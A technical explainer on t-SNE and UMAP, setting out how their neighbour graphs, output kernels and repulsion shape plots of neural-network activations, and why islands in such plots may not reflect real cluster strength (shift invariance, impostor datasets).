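# Do UMAP and t-SNE plots of neural activations show structure in the data or the kernel the method assumes?

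## How t-SNE and UMAP draw activations, and the terms needed to judge them

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) turn high-dimensional data into scatter plots. Each method takes a table with one row per data point and hundreds or thousands of columns, and returns two coordinates per row, so that points with similar rows tend to land close together. Biologists use the plots to look at cells, geneticists to look at populations. Researchers who study neural networks use them to look at activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce when it processes an input. Run n inputs through a network, record the d units of one layer, and the result is an n × d matrix, Y. The plot is an n × 2 matrix of positions, X. (Several papers in this literature swap the two letters.)

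Such plots often contain islands. How well these islands reflect categories that the network has learned depends on how much of the picture comes from Y and how much from the plotting method.

In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four grammatical constructions, including the ditransitive ("She gave him a book") and the "way" construction ("He fought his way to the top"). They ran the sentences through BERT, a language model, and at each of its 12 layers took the 768 numbers at a special position that serves as a summary of the sentence, so Y is 800 × 768 at each layer. They plotted Y with t-SNE and with multidimensional scaling, an older method designed to preserve all pairwise distances, and coloured each point by its construction. In the scaling plots, the four colours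 overlap in the first two layers and separate from the third onward, with the "way" sentences forming the tightest and most isolated group. Liu and Wu also computed separation scores and trained linear classifiers, and they conclude that BERT's representations "systematically encode constructional abstractions".

The practice is common. Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, describe a 2D plot of the latent space as the natural first step in finding out what a model has learned, and list 45 articles that take it. *SpidR* (2025) uses t-SNE to plot about 15,000 speech-sound vectors from the sixth layer of the SpidR speech model. It concludes that the space is well clustered by type of sound and that information about the speaker is not directly extractable. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses t-SNE to compare what different sparse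 autoencoders recover from a small language model. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.) *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) filters activations for tic-tac-toe boards to keep a chosen group of features before applying t-SNE.

### Three claims that a plot might support

Behind the phrase "the network has learned these categories" stand three separate claims.

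1. The activations are clustered. In the original d-dimensional space, the rows of Y fall into groups with gaps between them.
2. Training produced the clusters. They are learned structure, and would be weaker or absent in the raw inputs and in the same network with random weights.
3. The network uses the clusters. Its output depends on which group an activation falls into.

Suppose the 200 sentences in the "way" island really do form a tight group in 768 dimensions. They all contain the word "way", because the corpus search required it. BERT's attention layers mix information from every word of a sentence into the summary position, and layers with random weights would do some of that mixing too. The island might therefore reflect an abstract construction, or partly just the shared word, and a plot of the trained network alone cannot show which. A linear classifier that recovers the construction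 from the activations shows that the information is present, but not that BERT relies on it. Showing that BERT relies on it requires altering the activations and checking how the output changes.

A plot of one layer bears directly on the claim that the activations are clustered, and only indirectly on the other two. Draganov and Dohn give an informal demonstration of how indirect this can be. They trained an image network on handwritten digits and plotted its last convolutional layer at four moments in training. At three of them the network classified more than 90% of digits correctly, at the fourth 72%. Colleagues who looked at the plots picked out the bad one about half the time. That is better than the 25% of blind guessing, so the pictures did carry some information about the quality of the network, but far less than the usual reading of them supposes. (Draganov and Dohn do not report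 how many colleagues they asked.)

The plots can still be useful. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the field's specialists, defends them as a way to find new hypotheses, which researchers should then test by means other than the plots themselves.

### t-SNE, step by step

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, start by turning distances between data points into probabilities. Centre a Gaussian bell curve on the activation vector yᵢ. The affinity of point j to point i is the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour, if it picked in proportion to the height of the curve:

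p(j|i) = exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖yᵢ − yₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with the sum over all k other than i.

The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The user sets one number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the σᵢ that makes 2 to the power of the entropy of p(·|i) equal to it. Perplexity is a soft count of neighbours. For example, if a point has just two others, at distances 1 and 2, then σᵢ = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 and a perplexity of about 1.6. Typical settings run from 5 to 50; Liu and Wu used 30. Because every point gets its own width, points in dense and sparse regions have the same effective number of neighbours.

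Next comes a step that makes the affinities symmetric:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

This also gives each point a minimum total affinity to the others. Without that minimum, an outlier would have almost no affinity to any other point, and its position in the plot would barely affect the loss.

In the plot, similarity follows a different curve, the Cauchy kernel, which is also the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom (the "t" in the name):

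qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖xₖ − xₗ‖²)⁻¹, with the sum over all pairs k ≠ l.

The curve changes because a page has less room than the original space. Ten dimensions can hold eleven points that are all equally far apart, while a page can hold only three. Drawing the short distances accurately therefore pushes moderately distant points much too far out. With a Gaussian on the page, the many small attractions to those points pull everything towards the middle. The Cauchy curve has heavier tails. Before normalisation, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of about 2.1 under the curve exp(−distance²) and about 10 under the Cauchy curve. Dissimilar points can therefore sit far apart with little penalty, which opens gaps in the plot.

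The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). It penalises drawing neighbours far apart more directly than drawing distant points close together. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which are neighbours drawn far apart, adds about 0.23 to the sum, while a pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 adds about −0.02. The second mistake does harm only because the q's must sum to one, so a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others.

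Gradient descent then moves the points, a small step at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for one point is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)(1 + ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²)⁻¹,

which van der Maaten and Hinton compare to a set of springs. A pair attracts when p exceeds q and repels when q exceeds p. In the published version the points start as a tiny random cloud around the origin, and for the first 50 of 1,000 iterations the program multiplies all the p's by 4. This "early exaggeration" makes clusters contract into tight, widely separated clumps, which can then move past one another while there is still empty space.

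None of these steps uses the class labels, which only colour the points afterwards. Agreement between colours and islands in a t-SNE plot is therefore real information about Y, but it doesn't show how large the gaps in Y are.

### UMAP, step by step

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives the method from topology and category theory, but also describes the program's computation in terms of a weighted graph alone.

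The program finds the k nearest neighbours of every data point and joins each point to its neighbours to form the neighbour graph. In the simplified, unweighted form, the graph's adjacency matrix A has a 1 where two points are joined and a 0 elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix listing how many neighbours each point has in the graph. For three points in a chain, 1–2–3, the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

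UMAP itself uses graded weights. Let ρᵢ be the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour. The weight of the edge from i to j is

v(j|i) = exp(−max(0, ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

and the program picks σᵢ so that the k weights of point i sum to log₂ k. Take k = 4 and neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weights must sum to 2, and they come out at 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so even a remote outlier has one full-strength tie to the rest of the data. To merge the two directions of an edge, UMAP treats the weights as probabilities and computes the chance that at least one of the two edges exists: vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i)·v(i|j).

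On the page, similarity is

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²ᵇ).

The constants a and b are set by min-dist, which controls how tightly points can pack together. McInnes and colleagues regard this setting as essentially aesthetic. The defaults are a ≈ 1.93 and b ≈ 0.79. With a = b = 1, the formula is exactly t-SNE's Cauchy kernel, but UMAP, unlike t-SNE, does not divide by a sum over all pairs.

The loss is a cross-entropy, summed over pairs of points:

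Σ [ vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ/wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ)/(1 − wᵢⱼ)) ].

The first term of UMAP's loss pulls neighbours together, and the second pushes non-neighbours apart. Computing the second term in full would be slow because almost all pairs are non-neighbours. UMAP instead samples edges with a probability equal to their weight and pulls the two connected points together. After each pull, it pushes one of those points away from a few points drawn at random from the whole plot. This step, called negative sampling, makes the loss that UMAP effectively minimises differ from the published formula. The starting layout usually comes from eigenvectors of a normalised graph Laplacian rather than from random noise.

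t-SNE and UMAP are more similar than their published descriptions suggest. De Bodt and colleagues describe both as combining attraction between neighbours with repulsion between all points, and attribute UMAP's more compact islands to its stronger attraction. The exact edge weights matter little, although the t-SNE and UMAP papers both define them carefully.

### Kernels, covariance and MAP inference

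The probabilities in t-SNE are probabilities of picking a neighbour. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP, as published, specifies how probable a given matrix of activations is. *Towards One Model for Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Ravuri and Lawrence, 2024) supplies such a model by showing that both objectives approximate maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference when a kernel on the plotted positions sets the covariance between data points.

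Covariance first. Suppose a layer has four units, and three inputs produce these activations:

| | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| input 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| input 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Each row averages to zero, so the covariance between two data points is the product of their rows, taken entry by entry and averaged over the four units. It is 1.5 for inputs 1 and 2, and 0 for either of them with input 3. The full 3 × 3 table is YYᵀ/d. Most textbooks use "covariance" for the table of how pairs of units vary together across inputs, which is 4 × 4 here. In the MAP reading, it always means the n × n table between data points, with the units treated as repeated measurements.

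A kernel is a function that takes two positions and returns a similarity. The Cauchy kernel, 1/(1 + distance²), is one; the simplest is the linear kernel, which multiplies the two positions, so that 2 and 3 give 6. Now put the three inputs on a line in the plot, at 0, 1 and 3. The distances are 1, 2 and 3, and the Cauchy kernel gives the matrix

| | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
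| input 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| input 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| input 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

A table of similarities can be a covariance matrix only if no weighted sum of the values gets a negative variance. Suppose input 2 had a similarity of 0.9 to inputs 1 and 3, and those two had a similarity of 0 to each other. Then the quantity "value 1 minus value 2 plus value 3" would have a variance of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, which is impossible. With the Cauchy table, the same quantity has a variance of 1.8. Ravuri and Lawrence rely on the general fact that the Cauchy kernel is positive definite, which means that no weighted sum ever gets a negative variance, whatever the positions. Any plot therefore defines a valid covariance matrix.

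A Gaussian process applies this idea to all positions at once. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of positions are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by the kernel. With the table above and a mean of zero, if a unit has the value 2 for input 1, the best guess for its value is 1 for input 2 and 0.2 for input 3. Points close together in the plot should therefore have similar activations in each unit. The model also gives the expected distance between activation vectors as a function of their distance in the plot. Per unit, the expected squared difference is 1 for inputs 1 and 2, 1.6 for inputs 2 and 3, and 1.8 for inputs 1 and 3. It cannot exceed 2, however far apart the points are, because the kernel is never negative.

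The likelihood of a layout is the probability density of the observed activations under the model if that layout is correct. The layout above places inputs 1 and 2 close together, and a rival layout swaps inputs 2 and 3. If the four units are independent draws from the Gaussian model, the activations in the first table are about 20 times as probable under the original layout as under the rival (the log-likelihoods differ by exactly 3). This is expected, because the original layout places the two inputs with similar rows close together.

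A prior assigns each layout a probability before anyone looks at the data. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant, and MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference picks the layout with the highest posterior. If the two layouts have equal prior probability, the original is favoured by 20 to 1. A prior that favoured the rival by 30 to 1 would reverse the choice. Ravuri and Lawrence use a flat prior, which gives every position equal weight, so their MAP inference amounts to maximum likelihood. A Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM) searches for low-dimensional positions in this way, directly from the data covariance. The covariance in Ravuri and Lawrence's model contains the Cauchy kernel along with other terms, and they fit it to the graph Laplacian, where a GPLVM would use YYᵀ. Much of the uncertainty about their result comes from this substitution.

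The silhouette score measures how clustered a set of points is. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the average over all points lies between −1 and 1. Four points on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, clustered in two pairs, score 0.90. Moving the second pair to 2 and 3 lowers the score to 0.47. The score can be computed on the activations Y or on the positions X, but only the score on Y measures how clustered the activations are. The two scores can differ enormously, as *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) established for t-SNE.

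### Two ways to change a plot

The plot X depends on the activations Y and on several choices: the number of neighbours or the perplexity, the output kernel, the strength of the repulsion, and the starting layout. To judge a feature of the plot, we can run two experiments, at least in thought. In the first, we hold the choices fixed and change the activations. The feature is evidence about the activations to the extent that it responds to the relevant change. In the second, we hold the activations fixed and change the kernel or the constants. If the feature shifts, the method helped produce it.

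It is hard to predict by intuition how these plots will look. Draganov and Dohn ran UMAP on a flat sheet of points in three dimensions, on the same sheet with a line of points sticking out at a right angle, and on the sheet with heavy-tailed noise in the third direction. The three UMAP plots looked much the same, although principal component analysis (PCA), a linear projection onto the directions of greatest variance, showed the differences. They then added 10 or 20 points exactly on the surface of a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, which doesn't change its shape. The UMAP plots varied a great deal, while the PCA plots did not. Draganov and Dohn chose these toy data to make a point, but the results do rule out the assumption that the plot and the data change together.

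Plots can also show structure that the data lack. McInnes and colleagues sampled points uniformly from a solid cube, which contains no clusters. With a low number of neighbours, UMAP produced spurious structure from chance variation in the sample, which they liken to seeing constellations among the stars. The second experiment can detect this because the structure depends on the number of neighbours.

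If a researcher finds the same islands at every perplexity tried, and again with UMAP, the islands do not depend on what varied between the runs. But every run used an output kernel at or near the Cauchy curve, and every run reduced the activations to relations between near neighbours before placing any points. A feature that comes from either of these shared steps would survive all the checks. We therefore have to ask separately whether the data or the method produced each feature that a reader might take from the picture: which points share an island, how compact the islands are, how wide the gaps between them are, and how the islands lie relative to one another.

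## What survives of the activations in the neighbour graph

t-SNE and UMAP use the activations only at the start. Each program turns Y into a list of weighted pairs (the p's of t-SNE, the v's of UMAP), and from then on it computes every movement of the points from that list and the current layout. Anything about Y that the list omits can't reach the plot, except through the starting layout.

Current t-SNE programs keep only the nearest neighbours of each point, three times as many as the perplexity, and set every other affinity to zero (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020, *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*). With 800 sentences and a perplexity of 30, the program keeps 90 of each sentence's 799 possible neighbours. The affinities would be the same whether a sentence outside the 90 was slightly farther away than the last of them or a hundred times farther. UMAP keeps 15 neighbours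 by default.

### Replacing the weights with ones and zeros

Böhm and colleagues then discarded the weights too. Using MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, they joined two images whenever either was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and gave every edge the same weight. From this graph, t-SNE produced a picture "almost identical" to the default one, which uses Gaussian affinities and a perplexity of 30. UMAP's picture also changed little with the same graph.

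For UMAP there is an explanation in Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), *On UMAP's True Loss Function*, which derives the loss that the program minimises once sampling is taken into account. For a single pair, that loss has the form

−v log w − r log(1 − w),

where v is the weight of the edge, w is the similarity on the page, and r is the weight of the repulsion. It is lowest at w = v/(v + r). The repulsion weight r is tiny, because UMAP pushes a point away from only five random points for each pull. Suppose a point's edges have a total weight of 5. In one pass over the data it gets about 25 pushes, spread over 70,000 points, so r is about 0.0004. An edge of weight 1 then has a target similarity of 0.9996, and an edge of weight 0.16 has a target of 0.998. A missing edge has a target of 0. The graded weights have become ones and zeros before the points start to move. Damrich and Hamprecht also inverted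 the weights on gene-expression data from the worm *C. elegans*, so that the closest neighbours got the weakest ties, and the picture still came out similar.

Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with Contrastive Learning*, sum up both findings by saying that results "stay practically the same" with the binary graph. That is true of the overall look of the plots, which is what these comparisons judged, but less true of the fine detail. Mohebi, Bied and Lijffijt (2026), in *How smoothing the affinity matrix affects neighborhood preservation in t-SNE*, raised every affinity in a row to a power γ and rescaled the row to sum to one. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary t-SNE, higher values concentrate the weight on the closest neighbours, and γ = 0 makes all the weights equal. They then counted how many of each point's nearest neighbours in the data were still among its nearest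 neighbours in the plot. On MNIST at a perplexity of 30, ordinary t-SNE kept about 42% of the very closest neighbours and γ = 1.5 kept about 50%. Equal weights kept the fewest of these but did best for neighbourhoods of more than about 90 points.

The two results are compatible. Mohebi and colleagues spread equal weights over 90 or more neighbours, while Böhm and colleagues spread them over roughly 15, so the binary graph in the earlier test still distinguished close neighbours from the rest. But the weights do have some visible effect. When Mohebi and colleagues partly flattened them (γ = 0.5) without changing the activations, the gaps between the digits widened and the crowded middle of the MNIST plot broke up.

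A binary graph can't record how wide a gap is. Joining each of the four points from the silhouette example (0, 1, 10 and 11) to its single nearest neighbour gives a graph with two edges, one within each pair. Moving the second pair to 2.1 and 3.1 lowers the silhouette score to 0.50 but leaves the graph unchanged.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

t-SNE's Gaussian weights might seem to rescue the missing information, since they do depend on distance. They rescue less than one would expect. Write Dᵢⱼ for the squared distance between data points i and j, and add the same constant c to all of them. The affinity of j to i becomes

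exp(−(Dᵢⱼ + c)/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(Dᵢₖ + c)/2σᵢ²).

Every term in the numerator and denominator contains the factor exp(−c/2σᵢ²), so it cancels and leaves the original affinity. This holds for any width σᵢ, so the perplexity at each width is also unchanged, and the search for σᵢ stops at the same value. All the p's are therefore the same as before, and so are the loss, its gradient and every layout where the gradient is zero. The program produces the same plot if it starts from the same layout.

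Lee and Verleysen (2011) pointed out this property in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, three years after t-SNE appeared. They also noted that it depends on leaving the point itself out of the sum in the denominator. A point's distance to itself is always zero, even when the constant is added to every other distance, so including it would stop the factor from cancelling.

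Multiplying all the distances by a constant has no effect either, because each σᵢ grows or shrinks in proportion.

There is always a set of points with the enlarged distances. We can construct it by adding one new coordinate for each data point, equal to √(c/2) for that point and zero for every other point. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds c/2 + c/2 = c to their squared distance.

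Suppose two large clusters are the same size, with a squared distance of 1 between any two points in the same cluster and 4 between any two points in different clusters. The distances are then 1 and 2, so every point has a silhouette score of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding a constant gives the following.

| constant added | squared distance within | squared distance between | silhouette score | share of variance due to cluster |
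|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 9 | 10 | 13 | 0.12 | 13% |
| 96 | 97 | 100 | 0.015 | 1.5% |

All three rows have the same t-SNE solutions. At σ = 1, the heights of the Gaussian curve are 0.61 and 0.14 in the first row, and both are below 10⁻²⁰ in the last. The ratio is 4.5 to 1 in both rows, and t-SNE uses only the ratio. In the last row, a point is 9.85 away from members of its own cluster and 10 away from all other points. Few people who saw those distances would call that two clusters, yet the plot shows the same two islands as for the first row.

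Adding a constant to every squared distance changes UMAP's weights slightly. UMAP computes the weights from plain distances after subtracting the distance to the nearest neighbour, so a constant added to the plain distances would cancel exactly, but one added to their squares cancels only roughly. For a point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, adding 96 to the squared distances changes the weights from 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 to 1, 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. The neighbours stay the same, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances. Differences of this size in the weights should matter little, because UMAP's effective loss turns nearly all positive weights into ones.

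### Impostor datasets

Earlier work had shown that t-SNE separates clusters that are far enough apart in the data. Bergam and colleagues asked the converse question, whether separate groups in the plot imply clusters in the data. They proved a set of theorems about this using the fact that the constant cancels.

Their Theorem 3 shows that for any dataset, any division of it into clusters, and any fraction, however small, there is an impostor dataset that has exactly the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity but whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original. The proof gradually transforms the original dataset by shrinking its distances and adding a growing constant to their squares. As the distances become equal, the silhouette score moves continuously towards zero, so it passes through every value between the original score and zero.

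Corollary 4 considers a plot of two equal-sized clusters, each drawn as a single dot, which gives the plot a silhouette score of 1. For every score between 0 and 1, there is a dataset with that score for which this plot is an optimal solution. This is an extreme case because real plots never look like two dots, but Theorem 3 also covers ordinary plots.

The recipe works on real data. Bergam and colleagues applied it to a processed version of PBMC3k, a standard set of gene-expression measurements on blood cells, with 2,638 points and 50 dimensions. They scaled the squared distances down to a narrow range, added 1 to each, and used classical multidimensional scaling to construct a second dataset with those distances. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were almost indistinguishable, although the second dataset's clusters are much weaker. A tree diagram that merges the closest groups step by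 step had the same structure for both, because the recipe preserves the rank order of the distances.

Many researchers reduce their data to a few dozen principal components before running t-SNE, which partly helps to expose the impostors. The constant adds the same variance in every direction that the n points span, and PCA discards most of those directions, along with the variance added there. Among the components PCA keeps, the constant stretches the weak ones more than the strong ones, so the affinities no longer match exactly. Bergam and colleagues tried this on 1,000 points from a mixture of two Gaussians in 100 dimensions. Even after PCA, they found series of datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

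UMAP also drew similar clusters for the blood-cell data and its impostor, though in different positions. In a conference talk on the paper, Bergam warned against switching to UMAP as a remedy because it fails in similar ways.

### Near a simplex, tiny changes redraw the plot

A regular simplex is a set of points that are all equally far apart, such as the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Adding a large constant to a dataset's squared distances and then rescaling them brings the dataset as close to a regular simplex as one likes, without changing its t-SNE plots. In the example above, 97 and 100 become 0.97 and 1. So if t-SNE can produce a plot from some dataset, it can also produce that plot from data arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, which is Lemma 6 of Bergam and colleagues.

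Theorem 5 follows directly. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from a given number of points, however different, and any tolerance, there are two datasets, one for each plot, whose corresponding squared distances agree to within that tolerance. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points, all at distance 1 from one another. They changed the distances by at most about 1%, and both t-SNE and UMAP produced very different plots depending on the change.

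The cause is the search for σᵢ, which reaches the chosen perplexity however small the differences in distance are, so it treats differences of 3% the same as differences of 300%. For squared distances of 0.97 and 1, it finds a width ten times smaller than for 97 and 100, and the resulting affinities are identical.

The points of a simplex are all equidistant, so there are no differences in distance to magnify. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, proved that the best layout of more than three equidistant points puts all of them in one spot. All the p's are equal, so a perfect match needs equal distances on the page, and for more than three points those distances must be zero. They also proved that the best layout of random points on a high-dimensional sphere squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny ball. The second result assumes one fixed σ for all points, which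 is not how people run t-SNE, and it concerns the best possible layout, which gradient descent may never find. In their numerical examples, t-SNE could still separate two halves of a sphere if one zoomed in.

How worrying the instability is depends on how one measures a small change. Bergam and colleagues chose their perturbations deliberately, and a 1% change is small relative to the distances. But near a simplex, where all distances are almost equal, it is enough to reorder all of a point's neighbours. Two datasets with nearly the same distances can therefore have entirely different neighbour graphs, and we should expect a method that draws the graph to draw them differently.

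High-dimensional data often lie near a simplex, with nearly equal distances between points. Lee and Verleysen's calculation implies that if the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, the spread of the squared distances relative to their average is √(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions. This is 100% in two dimensions and about 5% in 768. Units in a network are usually correlated, so a layer with 768 units behaves as if it had fewer dimensions, and the distances between its activation vectors vary more than this.

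### The constant as noise

So far the constant has been a mathematical device, but noise produces it naturally. Suppose each activation vector is a clean vector plus independent noise spread over many units. Li, Kluger and Landa (2025), in *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise*, write the result as

observed squared distance = clean squared distance + rᵢ + rⱼ + cross terms,

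where rᵢ is the squared length of the noise on point i. The cross terms average zero and, in many dimensions, are small. If the noise has about the same length r at every point, all the squared distances grow by about 2r, which is the constant that t-SNE cancels.

Such noise enlarges only the diagonal of the covariance matrix between data points. Suppose two inputs have activations with a variance of 1 per unit and a covariance of 0.5. Their expected squared difference per unit is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Noise with a variance of 9 raises each variance to 10 and leaves the covariance at 0.5, so the expected squared difference rises to 19 and the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The t-SNE plot can't distinguish these two cases, so it gives no information about how large the diagonal is compared with the rest of the covariance matrix.

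Lee and Verleysen make a good case that this is a strength. In high dimensions, distances bunch around a large common value, while on a page they range from almost nothing to the full width of the plot, so no method can reproduce the original distances. Subtracting the common value makes the two sets of distances comparable, and t-SNE's affinities do this without needing an estimate of that value.

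They tested the idea on 1,000 points from a 30-dimensional Gaussian and on 1,000 MNIST digits. When they changed the affinities so that a point's distance to itself counted, which blocks the subtraction, the plots preserved neighbourhoods less well. They also made noisy copies of half the digits. Each image then had one near-duplicate at a very short distance, which limits how much can be subtracted, and ordinary t-SNE preserved neighbours beyond the first poorly. Its performance recovered when they treated the two closest neighbours as equally near.

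Bergam and colleagues concede that the invariance may help filter out noise, and one of their experiments illustrates this. They sampled from a mixture of two Gaussians in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more uniform as the dimension increased, but t-SNE still showed two groups, which correctly reflected the two Gaussians in the mixture.

Still, Lee and Verleysen measure quality by how much neighbourhoods in the data and in the plot overlap, which doesn't capture how strong the clusters are. Their experiments show that discarding the constant helps preserve neighbours, which nobody in this dispute denies, but they can't show that the constant is uninteresting.

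In neural activations the noise may be very interesting, because noise here means any part of an activation vector that one input does not share with the others. In a language model that could include most of what a particular sentence is about. Suppose the grammatical construction accounts for 60% of the variance in one layer and 1.5% in another, with the rest specific to each sentence, as in the first and last rows of the table. The t-SNE plots of the two layers would be the same. The second layer's plot would help someone looking for traces of the construction, but anyone who concluded from its islands that the layer is organised mainly by construction would be badly wrong.

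An exact impostor needs n − 1 dimensions, because the constant adds variance in every direction that n points span. The BERT layers that Liu and Wu plotted have 768 units for 800 sentences, so their activations could be at most an approximate impostor of a more strongly clustered set. If Gaussian noise across 768 units adds 9 to the squared distances in the example, the individual values fluctuate by about 0.6. This is well below the difference of 3 between the clusters, so the neighbours stay mostly in place while the silhouette score falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. Noise that adds 96 makes the values fluctuate by about 5, which would scramble many of the neighbours. A plot of a layer this size can therefore hide a fourfold loss of cluster strength, but random noise could not produce the most extreme impostors without also damaging the graph.

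The defence also requires the noise to be about equally strong at every point. When it isn't, rᵢ still cancels, since it appears in every distance from point i, but rⱼ does not. Points with little noise then look close to every other point, and points with a lot of noise look far from every other point. Li and colleagues placed 1,000 points on a circle in 10,000 dimensions and added noise whose strength varied along the circle, with some much noisier outliers. t-SNE broke the circle into several disconnected blobs. After they estimated the noise at each point and subtracted it from the distances, t-SNE recovered the circle. *Doubly-Stochastic Normalization of the Gaussian Kernel is Robust to Heteroskedastic Noise* (2020) offers another remedy, which is to scale the affinities so that the columns as well as the rows sum to one. Standard t-SNE does neither, and in such data even the list of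 neighbours is an unreliable guide to the clean geometry.

### Rank order

The neighbour graph records which points are nearest to each point. Any change to the distances that keeps their order, such as adding a constant or rescaling, leaves the graph unchanged. t-SNE's Gaussian weights also record the relative sizes of the differences between squared distances within a point's neighbourhood, so they can distinguish evenly spaced neighbours from neighbours with a jump in the middle. They do not record how large the jump is compared with the distances themselves.

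An island in a plot is thus evidence about neighbours. If the "way" sentences form an island, most of the sentences closest to a given "way" sentence in BERT's 768 dimensions are probably other "way" sentences. That is a fact about the activations, and a layer that ignored the construction and everything correlated with it would be very unlikely to produce it. The gap between the "way" sentences and the rest could still be wide, narrow or negligible. It is also worth checking the neighbours in Y, because ordinary t-SNE lost more than half of the very closest ones when Mohebi and colleagues counted them on MNIST.

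## How the output kernel and the repulsion shape the picture

If two runs share a neighbour graph and a starting layout, any difference between their plots comes from the method, because the runs use nothing else from the activations. The choices that matter most are the output kernel, which turns distance on the page into similarity, and the strength of the repulsion between points. Here δ is the distance between two points on the page and w is their similarity, which is 1/(1 + δ²) under the Cauchy kernel.

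### t-SNE as maximum likelihood over pairs

Imagine drawing edges at random from the neighbour graph. If all edges have equal weight, every pair of neighbours comes up with the same probability p, and no other pair ever comes up. The layout supplies a model of these draws, in which a pair comes up with probability w/Z. Here Z is the partition function, the sum of w over all pairs. The average log-probability of a draw under this model is

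Σ pᵢⱼ log(wᵢⱼ/Z) = Σ pᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ − log Z.

Maximum likelihood picks the positions that maximize this expression. The same positions minimize t-SNE's Kullback–Leibler loss, because that loss is the negative of the expression plus Σ p log p, which does not depend on the positions. Damrich and colleagues therefore treat t-SNE as a probability model fitted to the graph's edges, with the positions as its parameters.

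The term Σ p log w pulls neighbours together, and −log Z pushes all points apart because Z grows whenever two points move closer. No p appears in log Z, so the repulsion term does not use the activations.

### What UMAP's program minimises

Negative sampling makes UMAP's repulsion far weaker than the published loss implies. Write m for the number of random points per pull (five by default) and sᵢ for the total weight of point i's edges. Summed over all pairs, the effective loss that Damrich and Hamprecht derived is

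−Σ [ vᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + (m(sᵢ + sⱼ)/2n) log(1 − wᵢⱼ) ].

The attraction is the same as in the published loss, but the repulsion is about m/n as strong, apart from the factor s, which is around 5 at the default settings. Ravuri and Lawrence build their Gaussian model on this effective loss.

To check that the sampling weakens the repulsion, Böhm and colleagues ran UMAP on 6,000 MNIST images with 5, 500 and 2,000 random points per pull. With more pushes, the plot grew and the white space between clusters shrank. When they weakened each push in proportion to keep the total constant, the plot did not change. They also wrote a version of UMAP that computes all the pushes and lets the user set the repulsion weight. On all 70,000 images, a weight of 0.0001 gave a plot like ordinary UMAP's and a weight of 0.01 gave one like t-SNE's. At the published weight of 1, repulsion dominated the picture. They conclude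 that UMAP's condensed clusters are a lucky by-product of the sampling, and that the cross-entropy loss in the UMAP paper would have produced much worse plots.

### One constant between the two pictures

Computing Z requires a sum over all pairs, which is slow for large datasets. Noise-contrastive estimation replaces the sum with a classification task: mix the graph's edges with m times as many random pairs, and train a classifier to recognise the edges. Let N = n(n − 1) be the number of pairs, counted in both directions. The classifier gives each pair the probability

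(w/Z) / (w/Z + m/N)

of being an edge, and training adjusts Z along with the positions. If some layout can match the p's exactly, the best fit has w/Z = p, as in t-SNE.

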